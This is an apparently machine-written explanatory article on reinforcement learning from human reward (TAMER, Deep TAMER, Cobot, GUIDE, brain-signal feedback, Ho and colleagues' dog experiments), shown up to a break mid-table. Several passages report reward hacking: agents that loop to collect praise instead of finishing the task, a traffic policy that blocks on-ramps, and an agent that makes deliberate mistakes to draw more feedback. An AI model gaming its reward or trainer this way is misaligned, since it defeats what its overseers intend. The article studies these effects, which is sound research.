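# Human-Provided Reward as an Additional Signal in Reinforcement Learning

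## Reinforcement learning with a second reward from a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number that normally comes from the task itself, such as the score in a video game or the average speed in a driving simulator. A person watching the program can add a second number, positive for approval and negative for disapproval, and the program can learn from both. Since about 2000, researchers have built systems that learn from this kind of human signal, including a chat character, simulated robots and game-playing programs. They have used the person's reward either to speed up learning when the task's reward already specifies the goal correctly, or to change the goal when the task's reward specifies it badly.

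### The basic vocabulary

In a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a small flat, the control program is the agent, which acts and learns. The state at any moment consists of the vacuum's position, its battery charge, and which patches of floor are still dirty. The agent picks an action, such as rolling forward or turning left, and the action leads to a new state, which is partly random because the wheels can slip. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Each time a dirt sensor detects that the vacuum has picked up a patch of crumbs, the agent receives one point. These points are the environment reward, written R. Researchers model this arrangement as a Markov decision process (MDP), and many of them call the environment reward the "MDP reward".

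Rewards that come soon usually count for more than rewards that come late. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. With γ at 0.9, a reward delayed by three steps counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, as much. The return is the sum of all future rewards after discounting, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Because the return includes later rewards, a good policy may take the vacuum across a clean hallway, where it earns nothing, to reach a kitchen full of crumbs.

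Two more quantities describe single choices. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the average action value under the current policy. If turning toward the kitchen from the hallway has an action value of 8, turning toward the bedroom has 4, and the policy goes each way half the time, the average is 6. The kitchen turn then has an advantage of +2 and the bedroom turn −2. Advantage depends on what the agent already does, so once the vacuum always turns toward the kitchen, the average rises to 8 and the kitchen turn's advantage drops to zero, even though its action value is still 8.

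### Where the environment reward falls short

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the common complaint that environment rewards are often sparse, delayed, coarse, or only a rough proxy for what the designer wanted. A robot arm may register success only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it down in the right place. If the vacuum's sensor gave a reward only when the entire flat was clean, an agent that began with random turns might go a very long time without one, and until then it would have nothing to learn from. When a delayed reward arrives, the agent also has to work out which of several thousand turns contributed to it.

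Enough experience can overcome both problems, but Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that an agent may need millions of samples to learn one video game well. Knox and Stone (2008) point out in *TAMER* that long training wears out a physical robot's hardware, and early mistakes in high-stakes settings cost money.

An incomplete reward is a different problem because more experience doesn't fix it. A reward based on the dirt sensor, for example, doesn't account for a baby asleep in the nursery. Knox and Stone give the example of driving, where the designer wants the car to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast, and has to combine these goals into one number. They add that when an agent serves people, the right policy may depend on which person it serves. A reward that looks plausible can also lead to bad behavior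 when an agent optimizes it hard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives a traffic example in which the designer rewards high average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow, and the resulting policy may have vehicles block the highway on-ramps.

### Three places for a person's signal

Human reward is a number that a person, called the trainer, gives an agent to show approval or disapproval of what it does. Most trainers give it by pressing buttons. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, also filmed museum visitors as they trained a game-playing agent, to see whether a model could predict the button presses from their faces. A trainer needs to be able to judge how well the agent does the task, but doesn't need to be able to do it themselves.

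Human reward is a person's judgment of the agent's behaviour. A demonstration instead records a person performing the task, so that the agent can copy the behaviour or infer the goal behind it. A preference comparison is also a judgment, but a relative one, in which the person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour.

The designer has to decide where the agent will use the trainer's number. Bahrpeyma's review sorts methods by their relation to the environment reward, using its own classes, which are not established elsewhere in the field. Three of them matter for human reward. To see how they differ, suppose the vacuum's owner presses a disapproval button whenever it heads for the nursery.

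- **Human reward replaces the environment reward.** The designer disconnects the dirt sensor, and the vacuum learns from the owner's presses alone.
- **Human reward joins the environment reward.** The agent learns from a sum such as R + βĤ. Here Ĥ is the human-reward model, a learned function that predicts what the trainer would give for an action in a state, and β is the combination weight, which sets how strongly that prediction counts. A press of disapproval now cancels some of the points for crumbs.
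- **Human reward influences the choice of action and stays out of the reward.** The owner's presses make the nursery turn less likely, while the agent's estimates of return go on counting crumbs and nothing else. Methods that use the trainer's signal to adjust the policy directly also belong here.

Bahrpeyma has one more class, for methods that reassign a task's existing reward across time steps or goals, but puts none of the interactive human methods in it.

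Most researchers in the field use "reward shaping" to mean adding an extra reward to R in order to speed up or steer learning. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, observed that researchers mostly suggested this approach when they discussed combining human reward with reinforcement learning. So it is a little surprising that none of the four interactive human methods Bahrpeyma classifies is additive. Two replace the environment reward. The other two leave it unchanged, with one treating the trainer's feedback as a label that marks an action right or wrong and the other treating it as an advantage. This count is only weak evidence about the field, since Bahrpeyma gathered papers by following citations and states that the set is not representative. Additive systems do exist, and Knox and Stone tested one in the same paper. Still, the lack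 of additive methods in Bahrpeyma's set suggests that readers can learn little from "human feedback" in a paper's title about how the learning algorithm uses that feedback.

### Guidance or correction

A sum like R + βĤ does not show why the second term was added. Knox and Stone state their reason unusually clearly. In their combined methods, only the environment reward specifies optimal behaviour, and the human-reward model "provides guidance but not an objective". The agent can use the trainer's knowledge of the task to skip some trials it would otherwise need, while R still defines the goal. In the flat, for example, the owner presses the approval button when the vacuum turns toward the kitchen, which leads it sooner to crumbs it would eventually have found anyway.

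Correction instead assumes that the written reward may be wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suppose that the designer has a true reward in mind, which nobody can observe directly, and has written down a proxy for it. The proxy is misspecified if the best policy under it earns less true reward than the best policy under the true reward. Any true reward equals the proxy plus some correction term, so they learn that term from preference comparisons. They hope that a proxy can produce terrible behaviour and still be wrong about only a few kinds of step, in which case a small repair is easier than learning a whole reward function from scratch.

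*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a weight times the predicted human reward to the environment reward, the same form of sum as Knox and Stone's. Its motive is different, because people may want a safer action than the one that scores best on the task. The agent's stated objective is to maximize the two terms jointly, so the human reward is part of the goal.

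How to evaluate the trained agent depends on the purpose of the human reward. In classical reward shaping, as Bahrpeyma describes it, the agent trains on the sum of the two rewards, but the researcher evaluates it on R alone. This test is right when the human reward is meant as guidance, but it can be misleading when the reward is meant as correction. If the owner's disapproval keeps the vacuum out of the nursery at nap time, the vacuum will pick up fewer crumbs, and a researcher who looks only at R will record a loss of performance even though the human reward did what the owner wanted.

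The same distinction appears in the theory. Policy invariance means that an added signal leaves the best policy under the environment reward unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one family of added rewards has this property whatever the environment's dynamics, under standard assumptions. The designer assigns every state a score Φ, called the potential function, and adds a reward equal to the discounted change in score, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′. This property is very useful when the added reward is meant as guidance, because a clumsy trainer might slow the vacuum's learning but could not change which behaviour counts as best.

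An added signal with policy invariance is useless for correction because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the best policy under R takes the vacuum through the nursery. That policy remains the best one however often the owner presses the disapproval button. The signal may keep the vacuum out for a while during learning, but an agent that goes on to find the best policy will still go through the nursery, and the shortfall that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define will be as large as it would have been without the signal.

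A correction must therefore be able to change which policy is best, so it can also lead to a worse policy if the trainer is mistaken or Ĥ predicts the trainer badly. No technical method can remove the choice that Ng and colleagues' theorem leaves open, because comparing the two numbers does not show which is right. Somebody has to decide, on grounds outside the learning algorithm, whether to trust R.

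### Origins

Animal trainers use the term "shaping" for rewarding successive approximations of a behaviour: first any turn toward the lever, then a step, then a touch. The usual reference is B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning in the 1930s. A familiar later form is clicker training, in which the trainer first pairs a click with food and then uses the click itself as the reward. In animal shaping, the trainer has no second reward to combine with their own. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the term, and Knox and Stone (2010) explain in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* that some use it in the animal trainer's sense, but more often they reserve it for methods that merge an extra signal with the environment reward.

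In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) describe the first well-known software agent to learn from both praise and punishment. The agent, also called Cobot, operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world active since 1990. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions, which included staying silent, bringing up a topic such as sports or politics, starting a word game called a roll call, commenting on the mood of the room, and introducing two users to each other. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also treated two of their existing playful verbs, "hug" and "spank", as weak praise and weak punishment. It learned separate values for each user and blended the policies of whoever was present, so that one active trainer could not determine its behavior for everyone.

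Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users responded to 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. The most active user, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly loved roll calls. Cobot's learned policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99.

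By the standard measure, though, the experiment looked like a failure, because the average reward Cobot received fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people's tastes changed, so a joke that amused them in May could annoy them by August. The other is that people stopped giving feedback once Cobot had learned their preferences. Two users, M and one other, fit the second explanation, since both sent less feedback as Cobot came to match their wishes. This is weak evidence, and the researchers found the first explanation hard to quantify. Because there was no environment reward, they had no independent score to compare with the human one, and had to judge success by comparing what Cobot had learned with what particular users seemed to like.

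In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen learned from the sum of the task's reward and a human trainer's reward. The algorithm treated the trainer's reward as feedback on what the robot had just done, but user studies showed that people also used it to direct what the robot would do next.

Two years later, Knox and Stone removed the environment reward. In their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns a model of the trainer's reward and picks the action the model rates highest. They considered learning from the person alone hard enough to study by itself, and left combining it with environment reward for later work. In experiments published from 2010 on, they restored the environment reward, R, as the only definition of good behaviour and used the model of the trainer's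 reward to help the agent achieve it.

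## How approval and disapproval become a learnable signal

A button press gives the agent a number and a time. The agent still has to work out which of its actions the trainer was judging and how that feedback applies to situations the trainer has never judged. TAMER, in which the agent learns from human reward alone, addresses both problems, and several later systems build on it.

### Input devices

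The simplest device is a pair of keys. In the museum study by Li and colleagues, one key sent +1 and the other −1, and the space bar paused learning so that the trainer could watch the current policy. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog with a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. Participants rated the dog after every step, which works only if the agent can wait for each rating. For a moving robot, the same researchers used a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for −1, +1 and +4, and added up presses made in quick succession.

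### Which action the trainer meant

People usually give feedback about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. This delay matters when the agent acts quickly. Knox and Stone report in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that, in their experience, a trainer can judge each action separately if several seconds pass between actions, but not if the agent takes several actions per second. A fast agent therefore needs a credit assignment rule to divide each piece of feedback among recent actions.

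In TAMER, the designer chooses a probability distribution for the trainer's delay in giving feedback. If an action lasts from time t₁ to t₂ and the trainer presses the button at time T, the action's credit is the probability that the delay is between T − t₂ and T − t₁. Suppose the robot vacuum acts every 0.2 seconds, and its designer assumes all delays from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds are equally likely. The owner presses the approval button (+1) at 10.0 seconds and again at 10.2 seconds.

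| Time of action (seconds) | Credit from press at 10.0 | Credit from press at 10.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0–9.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.2–9.4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 9.4–9.6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 9.6–9.8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 9.8–10.0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10.0–10.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The action just before each press gets no credit from that press, because the owner could not have reacted so quickly. If only one of the credited actions deserved the praise, its neighbours still get some of it. This error should shrink over many presses, because the deserving action keeps appearing in the window while its neighbours vary. Li and colleagues' agent learned from totals like those in the last column.

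More button presses do not correct a wrong assumption about the delay. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) notes that people sometimes give feedback on actions that have not happened yet. An owner might press the disapproval button as the vacuum approaches the nursery door, to keep it out, and the rule above would assign the disapproval to whatever the vacuum did half a second earlier.

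MacGlashan and colleagues spread credit differently on their robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They applied each button press to what the robot had done six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds, and gave older actions a decaying share. That share halved roughly every half second for the −1 and +1 buttons, but about every four minutes for the +4 button. Since they trained each behaviour in under two minutes, one +4 press rewarded practically everything the robot had done in the session.

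### A model of the trainer

Cobot's designers used people's rewards directly in a standard learning algorithm. Knox and Stone instead had the agent learn a model of human reward, Ĥ(s, a). A model is useful because feedback is rare and the agent has to keep acting after the trainer leaves. It can also apply a judgment about one state to similar states, where the judgment usually still holds. An owner who has kept a robot vacuum out of the nursery once should not have to repeat the lesson for every position the vacuum might be in.

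Once the agent has assigned credit, learning Ĥ is an ordinary regression problem. In the simplest version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, w·φ(s, a). When the agent receives a human reward h for an action, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts the weights by a small step α:

w ← w + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))φ(s, a)

It then picks the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state. Suppose the vacuum is in the hallway and predicts 0.5 for turning toward the bedroom and 0.3 for turning toward the kitchen. It turns toward the bedroom, and the owner presses −1. If α is 0.2 and the bedroom turn has its own feature, the prediction for that turn falls by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, to 0.2, so next time the vacuum turns toward the kitchen. Knox and Stone found that their agents explored enough by always taking the top-rated action, because a trainer who disapproves of an action eventually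 pushes its prediction below that of some alternative. They add that the agent needs another way to explore if the trainer does not know about a good action.

The rule can ignore future rewards, even though reinforcement learning is concerned with long-term return, because the trainer has already considered where the action leads. An owner who approves of the vacuum crossing a clean hallway, for example, has already taken the crumbs in the kitchen into account. TAMER therefore treats the press as a judgment of the action itself and sets the discount factor γ to 0. The predictions do not have to match the trainer's numbers, as long as they rank the actions in each state correctly.

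Agents learn quickly this way. The first TAMER agent for Tetris cleared more than 50 lines per game on average by its third game, which Knox and Stone describe as ten times faster than the best autonomous learners. Li and colleagues report that in a version of Super Mario, a TAMER agent trained by one of the researchers reached 120 points in 12 episodes, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm took about 500 episodes. A more elaborate algorithm eventually outscored the human-trained agent, reaching about 149 points, close to the best possible.

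Li and colleagues also saw trainers change their goals. Museum visitors first taught Mario to run right to finish the level, which earns 100 points. Many then taught tricks that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms, and the agents' scores fell. Scores alone can't show whether trainers taught badly or taught toward a different goal, but at least part of the drop here seems to come from the change in goal.

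### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

A weighted sum works only if a designer has supplied useful features, such as "nursery door ahead". *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the sum with a neural network that learned from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. The two most recent screens contain 51,200 pixel values, too many to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. So before collecting any feedback, the researchers used screens from random play to train a network to compress each pair into 100 numbers and rebuild the images from them. The trainers' feedback was then needed only to fit a small network that took these numbers as input, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions.

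They also changed how the agent uses credit. Deep TAMER minimizes a weighted loss,

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is now the action's credit. Take the owner's first press in the table, which gives three actions a credit of 1/3 each. In Li and colleagues' version, the agent learns to predict 1/3 for each action. In Deep TAMER it learns to predict the full +1 for each, and the credit of 1/3 sets how much an error counts. Warnell and colleagues think this fits the trainer's intention better, since a person who approves of an action is not approving of a third of it.

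Bowling needed a much longer delay window. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell before giving feedback, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered, so the researchers spread credit evenly over delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 actions per second, each press applied to about 76 actions. The agents learned less well with a distribution based on ordinary reaction times, which had an average delay of about half a second.

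Trainers gave about one signal for every 25 actions, or on the order of 1,000 in a 15-minute session. To learn more from each signal, Deep TAMER stores it in a feedback replay buffer with the actions it may refer to. The agent updates Ĥ as soon as a new signal arrives, and also every ten actions using a random sample from the buffer. In 100 actions, it makes about four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback.

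Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs. On average, the agents passed the trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Deep reinforcement learning methods of the time had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training on the game's own score. The original TAMER, which used a weighted sum, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes.

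The result is good evidence that people can teach a task they perform badly. The agent never used the game's score, but the trainers wanted what the game rewards, so their feedback guided the agent toward a goal the score already measured correctly. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Bowling, because Warnell and colleagues tested only this game, with trainers who were beginners at it. In a later study with a modified Bowling game, where the agent chose a starting position and a spin for each throw, ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well as human-guided methods. The advantage of human feedback may therefore depend a good deal on how the game presents its choices.

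### When the trainer goes quiet

TAMER makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback. Knox and Stone point out that a silent trainer may be distracted, or may have stopped because the agent now behaves well. If the agent treated silence as a reward of zero, the rewards it predicts for its best actions would fall back toward zero once a satisfied trainer stopped giving feedback.

Skipping the update when the trainer is silent is safe, but it can waste information. If a trainer punishes every mistake and rarely gives praise, silence suggests approval. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that accounts for the trainer's habits and also learns from silence. It learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a plain number.

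Trainers often fall silent as training goes on. In all four groups of Li and colleagues' study, feedback rose at first and then fell steeply. Fatigue or satisfaction could explain this pattern, as could trainers' tendency to judge an action against the agent's current policy. An agent can regain some of the feedback by making mistakes on purpose. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had an agent choose actions it rated lower whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agent performed worse.

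Li and colleagues tried competition instead. Visitors, who usually came with family or friends, trained their agents in the same room, and half of the conditions showed them a leaderboard. The leaderboard led to better agents, especially among the best trainers. It also appeared to increase feedback early in training, but this increase was not statistically significant.

### Continuous feedback and a stand-in

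*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced feedback buttons with a scale, which removed most of the gaps in feedback. The trainer hovers a mouse over the scale while watching the agent, and the system reads a value between −1 and 1 at every decision. Because the values arrive continuously, the researchers did not divide credit among earlier actions. Instead, they shifted the whole stream back in time, by two seconds in Bowling and one second in two maze games, after trying out the delay on themselves.

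GUIDE adds the trainer's feedback value to the environment reward at each step, while a neural network learns to predict that value from the state and action. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and the network's predictions replace the trainer's feedback for another ten minutes. In TAMER, by contrast, the agent uses the human-reward model, Ĥ, to choose its actions from the start.

Fifty adults with no training in the tasks took part, far more than in most similar earlier studies. In the maze games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch a fleeing opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percent higher than that of the same learning algorithm without a trainer. GUIDE also reached that algorithm's final level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. However, GUIDE's agent also learned from the environment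 reward and Deep TAMER's did not, so this second comparison does not show that hovering is better than pressing buttons.

Trainers differed a lot. Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone six short cognitive tests, and people with higher scores trained better agents. The tests that involved mentally rotating shapes and fitting them together predicted success best. The evidence for the network that stands in for the trainer is weaker. The researchers plotted its predictions on new behaviour and judged them sensible, but this does not show how much it contributed to the results in the second ten minutes. A network that copies a trainer also copies the trainer's inconsistencies, and Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found that the same 50 people's scores for similar behaviour drifted over time.

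### Feedback from faces

Researchers have also tried to infer a trainer's judgment from facial expressions. In the museum study, Li and colleagues kept usable data from 498 of 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72. They trained a neural network on two-second clips of the visitors' faces, each centred on a key press, to predict whether the press was positive or negative. The network was right 66% of the time for visitors who only trained an agent, and 78% of the time for those who also saw the leaderboard and had been told that their expressions would count, which led them to exaggerate.

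The agents had learned only from visitors' key presses, so the researchers replayed the recorded sessions with predicted presses in place of the real ones. In the group where predictions were 78% accurate, agents scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when they learned from the true sign of every press. In the other three groups, they did little better than with random feedback. The test was easier than real use because every clip came from a moment when the visitor had chosen to judge the agent. A working system would also have to ignore expressions unrelated to the agent, such as a smile at a friend's joke.

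### Feedback from brain signals

When people notice a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot make errors. A classifier estimated the probability that each recording contained this response, and lower probabilities produced higher rewards. The researchers added this reward to a sparse environment reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 0% under the sparse reward alone and 54% under a detailed reward written by hand.

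The gain was less clear in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up with the same recordings and a longer training run. The simulated arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without brain signals and 37% with them at the best weight, but only 14% when the researchers weighted them more heavily. Results also varied widely between runs. None of the 12 people had watched the simulated arm, so the experiments can show that an agent learns despite a reward this noisy, but not that it learned what these people thought of its behaviour.

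Another method shines infrared light through the forehead to measure blood flow in the brain. The signal lags by five to seven seconds, much slower than a button press. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two game-playing agents. Their classifiers for separating good behaviour from bad averaged 67% on the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. The score dropped to 46% with three grades of behaviour instead of two.

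In July 2026 the group used the robot recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the brain signal to the reward made almost no difference, but using it to adjust the agent's action values sped up learning, provided the agent received the recordings early in training. The benefit shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the classifier's output, which suggests that the benefit came from the signal.

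This signal probably does not express approval, though. The classifiers learned from labels based on how far the robot's behaviour departed from that of programs that already performed the task well. The researchers did not ask participants for their opinions, and they acknowledge assuming that those opinions would agree with the labels. If the task's reward were wrong, programs that excelled at it would misbehave, and a classifier trained on these labels would count a participant's reaction to the same misbehaviour as a sign of success. Such a signal can guide an agent toward the stated goal but is poorly suited to correcting that goal.

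## What people mean when they reward an agent

TAMER treats a press of the approval button as a judgment of one action that already accounts for the action's consequences. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm would treat the same press as reward to accumulate, and researchers have built agents on at least two other interpretations. Each interpretation leads to a different learning rule, so agents that receive identical feedback can behave very differently.

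### Four readings of +1

Suppose a robot vacuum in the hallway turns toward the kitchen, and its owner presses +1. The owner could mean any of the following.

| Reading | Meaning of +1 | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A point to collect, along with as many later points as possible | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(h + γ max Q(s′, a′)) |
| Action value | This turn and everything that follows from it are worth 1 | Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α(h − Ĥ(s, a)) |
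| Advantage | This turn is better than the agent's usual behaviour here | θ ← θ + αh∇ log π(s, a) |
| Label | This turn is right | P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ) |

As before, h is the trainer's feedback and α is the size of each learning step. The policy π gives each action a probability and has adjustable parameters θ. Changing θ in the direction ∇ log π(s, a) makes the action more likely. C is the probability that a label is correct, and Δ is the number of approvals for the action minus the number of disapprovals.

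The rules can change the agent's estimate in opposite directions. Let α be 0.2 and γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent currently values the kitchen turn at 3 and the best action after it at 4. Under the reward reading, the press raises the estimate to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (1 + 3.6) = 3.32. Under the action-value reading, it lowers the estimate to 3 + 0.2 × (1 − 3) = 2.6, because 1 is less than the current estimate. The advantage reading changes the policy directly instead of correcting an estimate. If the vacuum turned each way half the time, a typical policy would now choose the kitchen about 55% of the time. Under the label reading, with C at 0.8, the probability that the kitchen turn is right rises from 50% to 80%.

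### A dog that never goes indoors

A task with a single choice can't show whether people mean a reward as reinforcement or as communication, because a dog that gets a biscuit for pressing a lever will press it again in either case. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) therefore used a task in which the learner could walk in circles.

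A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house at the top right by going up, up, right, right. The four tiles off this path are a garden the dog must stay out of. Suppose the owner praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one. If the dog goes up, up and right, then down twice through the garden and left to its starting tile, it is praised four times, including for the last step back onto the path, and scolded twice. If praise counts as +0.5 and a scolding as −0.5, the dog gains one point from the loop and can start again.

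This is a positive reward cycle: a sequence of steps that returns the learner to where it began with a net gain. If F is the feedback for each step, the condition is

F(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿF(sₙ, aₙ, s₀) > 0

The episode and the praise both end when the dog goes into the house. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the four correct steps earn a total discounted reward of 1.72, while walking the loop forever earns 2.04. A dog that maximizes reward will therefore stay outside, while one that treats praise as a sign of the right step will go in.

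In Experiment 1a, 39 people each watched 24 dogs take one step apiece, which covered every possible move on the grid. They responded to each step on a slider from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between. Ho and colleagues also asked which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would accept, and 35 people thought it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. The researchers used these answers to check whether people knowingly produced cycles that, by their own account, a dog would find worthwhile. Thirty-six of the 39 produced at least one. The six-step loop through the garden earned an average of +1.20.

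The evidence against the reward reading is stronger than the evidence for any one alternative. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the label reading predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could have earned praise by walking back and forth on the path. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the experiment, found only one participant whose feedback suited a reward-maximizing dog.

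The slider mixed physical feedback, such as a biscuit, with verbal feedback, such as "good dog", which might not count as a real reward. Experiment 1b separated the two, giving 40 people a purely physical scale, with a shock, a tap, a rub and a biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal one. In the physical group, 36 people knowingly produced a cycle, compared with 35 in the verbal group.

### Rewards after the dog has learned

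People might praise each step at first and stop once the dog knows the way, which would break the cycle. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog for eight game days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance, but the participants believed they were teaching it. It improved steadily, walked the route perfectly on days six and seven, and took the six-step loop on day eight. Participants still rewarded the loop +0.67 on average. Their rewards for the correct steps before the last one had declined, but were still about 0.65 on the final day.

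In Experiment 2b, 41 people trained a dog that behaved perfectly for seven days before it took the loop. This time the loop earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, and the correct steps earned about 0.43. So people do reduce their rewards for a successful learner, but slowly and incompletely. Ho and colleagues point out that they tested only this cycle, so others may remain. People also cut their rewards after a long run of perfect behaviour, which a dog that maximizes reward might never produce.

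Experiment 3a tested this with dogs that did learn from feedback. Each of 180 people trained one of six types for ten game days, and each day ended at the house or after ten steps. Four types maximized reward. Two of these learned by trial and error and two planned ahead using a map of the tiles, and in each pair one began with high hopes for steps it had not tried. The other two types treated feedback as evidence about the policy the trainer wanted, π*, and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

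P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × the product of P(feedback | state, action, π*) over all steps so far

They differed only in their starting probabilities. One gave all 2,592 possible policies equal probability, and the other included only the 398 that would be best if each tile were simply good, bad or neutral.

People taught all six types of dog to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred the trainer's policy consistently went into the house. The reward-maximizing dogs stayed outside and collected praise along the path, and those that planned ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error. Trainers did not reduce the praise these dogs were exploiting, and they gave the planners slightly more of it.

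The reward-maximizing dogs could learn the task. A simulated trainer taught all six types by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backward or into the garden. Two further experiments, each with 180 people, gave the same main result. One used dogs that never took random steps, and the other used a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. Still, ten short days may be too few for people to notice what a learner is doing, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether people would treat rewards as incentives in other settings.

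*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general argument for their view. A student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading the work. If praise were only a reward to maximize, the habit should fade, just as an animal stops using a path that no longer leads to honey. The student has instead taken the praise as information about the value of writing clearly. The argument rests on familiar cases, but it fits what most trainers want, which is for the agent to keep behaving well after they leave.

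### Discounting as a partial cure

A designer can suppress cycles by discounting human reward steeply. With γ at 0.5 in the example above, going into the house is worth 0.94 and walking the loop forever is worth 0.81, so the dog goes in. TAMER sets γ to 0, so no later praise can make up for a scolding now.

Such short-sighted learning makes more work for the trainer. Ho and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper by Knox and Stone, say that it prevents useful generalization to future actions. If a dog that learns with γ = 0 gets a biscuit only at the door, it learns that the last step is good but nothing about the three before it, so the trainer has to judge those as well. With a high γ, the dog could work out the value of the earlier steps from the biscuit alone, but then any praise along the way may create a loop. MacGlashan and colleagues add that a far-sighted version of TAMER, which Knox and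 Stone also studied, needs a model of the environment and special treatment of how episodes end.

### Feedback that depends on the agent's habits

The action-value and label readings both assume that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. For the first two episodes, a bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for its first step.

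On the scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the bad dog gave this same step an average of +9.8, those who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8.

An advantage changes in a similar way because it subtracts the average value of what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = Σ π(s, a′)Q(s, a′)

For illustration, we can assign the green route a value of 2, the detour 5 and the shortest route 8. These values stay fixed as long as the dog's behaviour elsewhere does not change. We can also assume the dog takes its usual route 90% of the time and each of the others 5%.

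| Dog's usual route | V | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green tiles | 2.45 | +2.55 | +9.8 |
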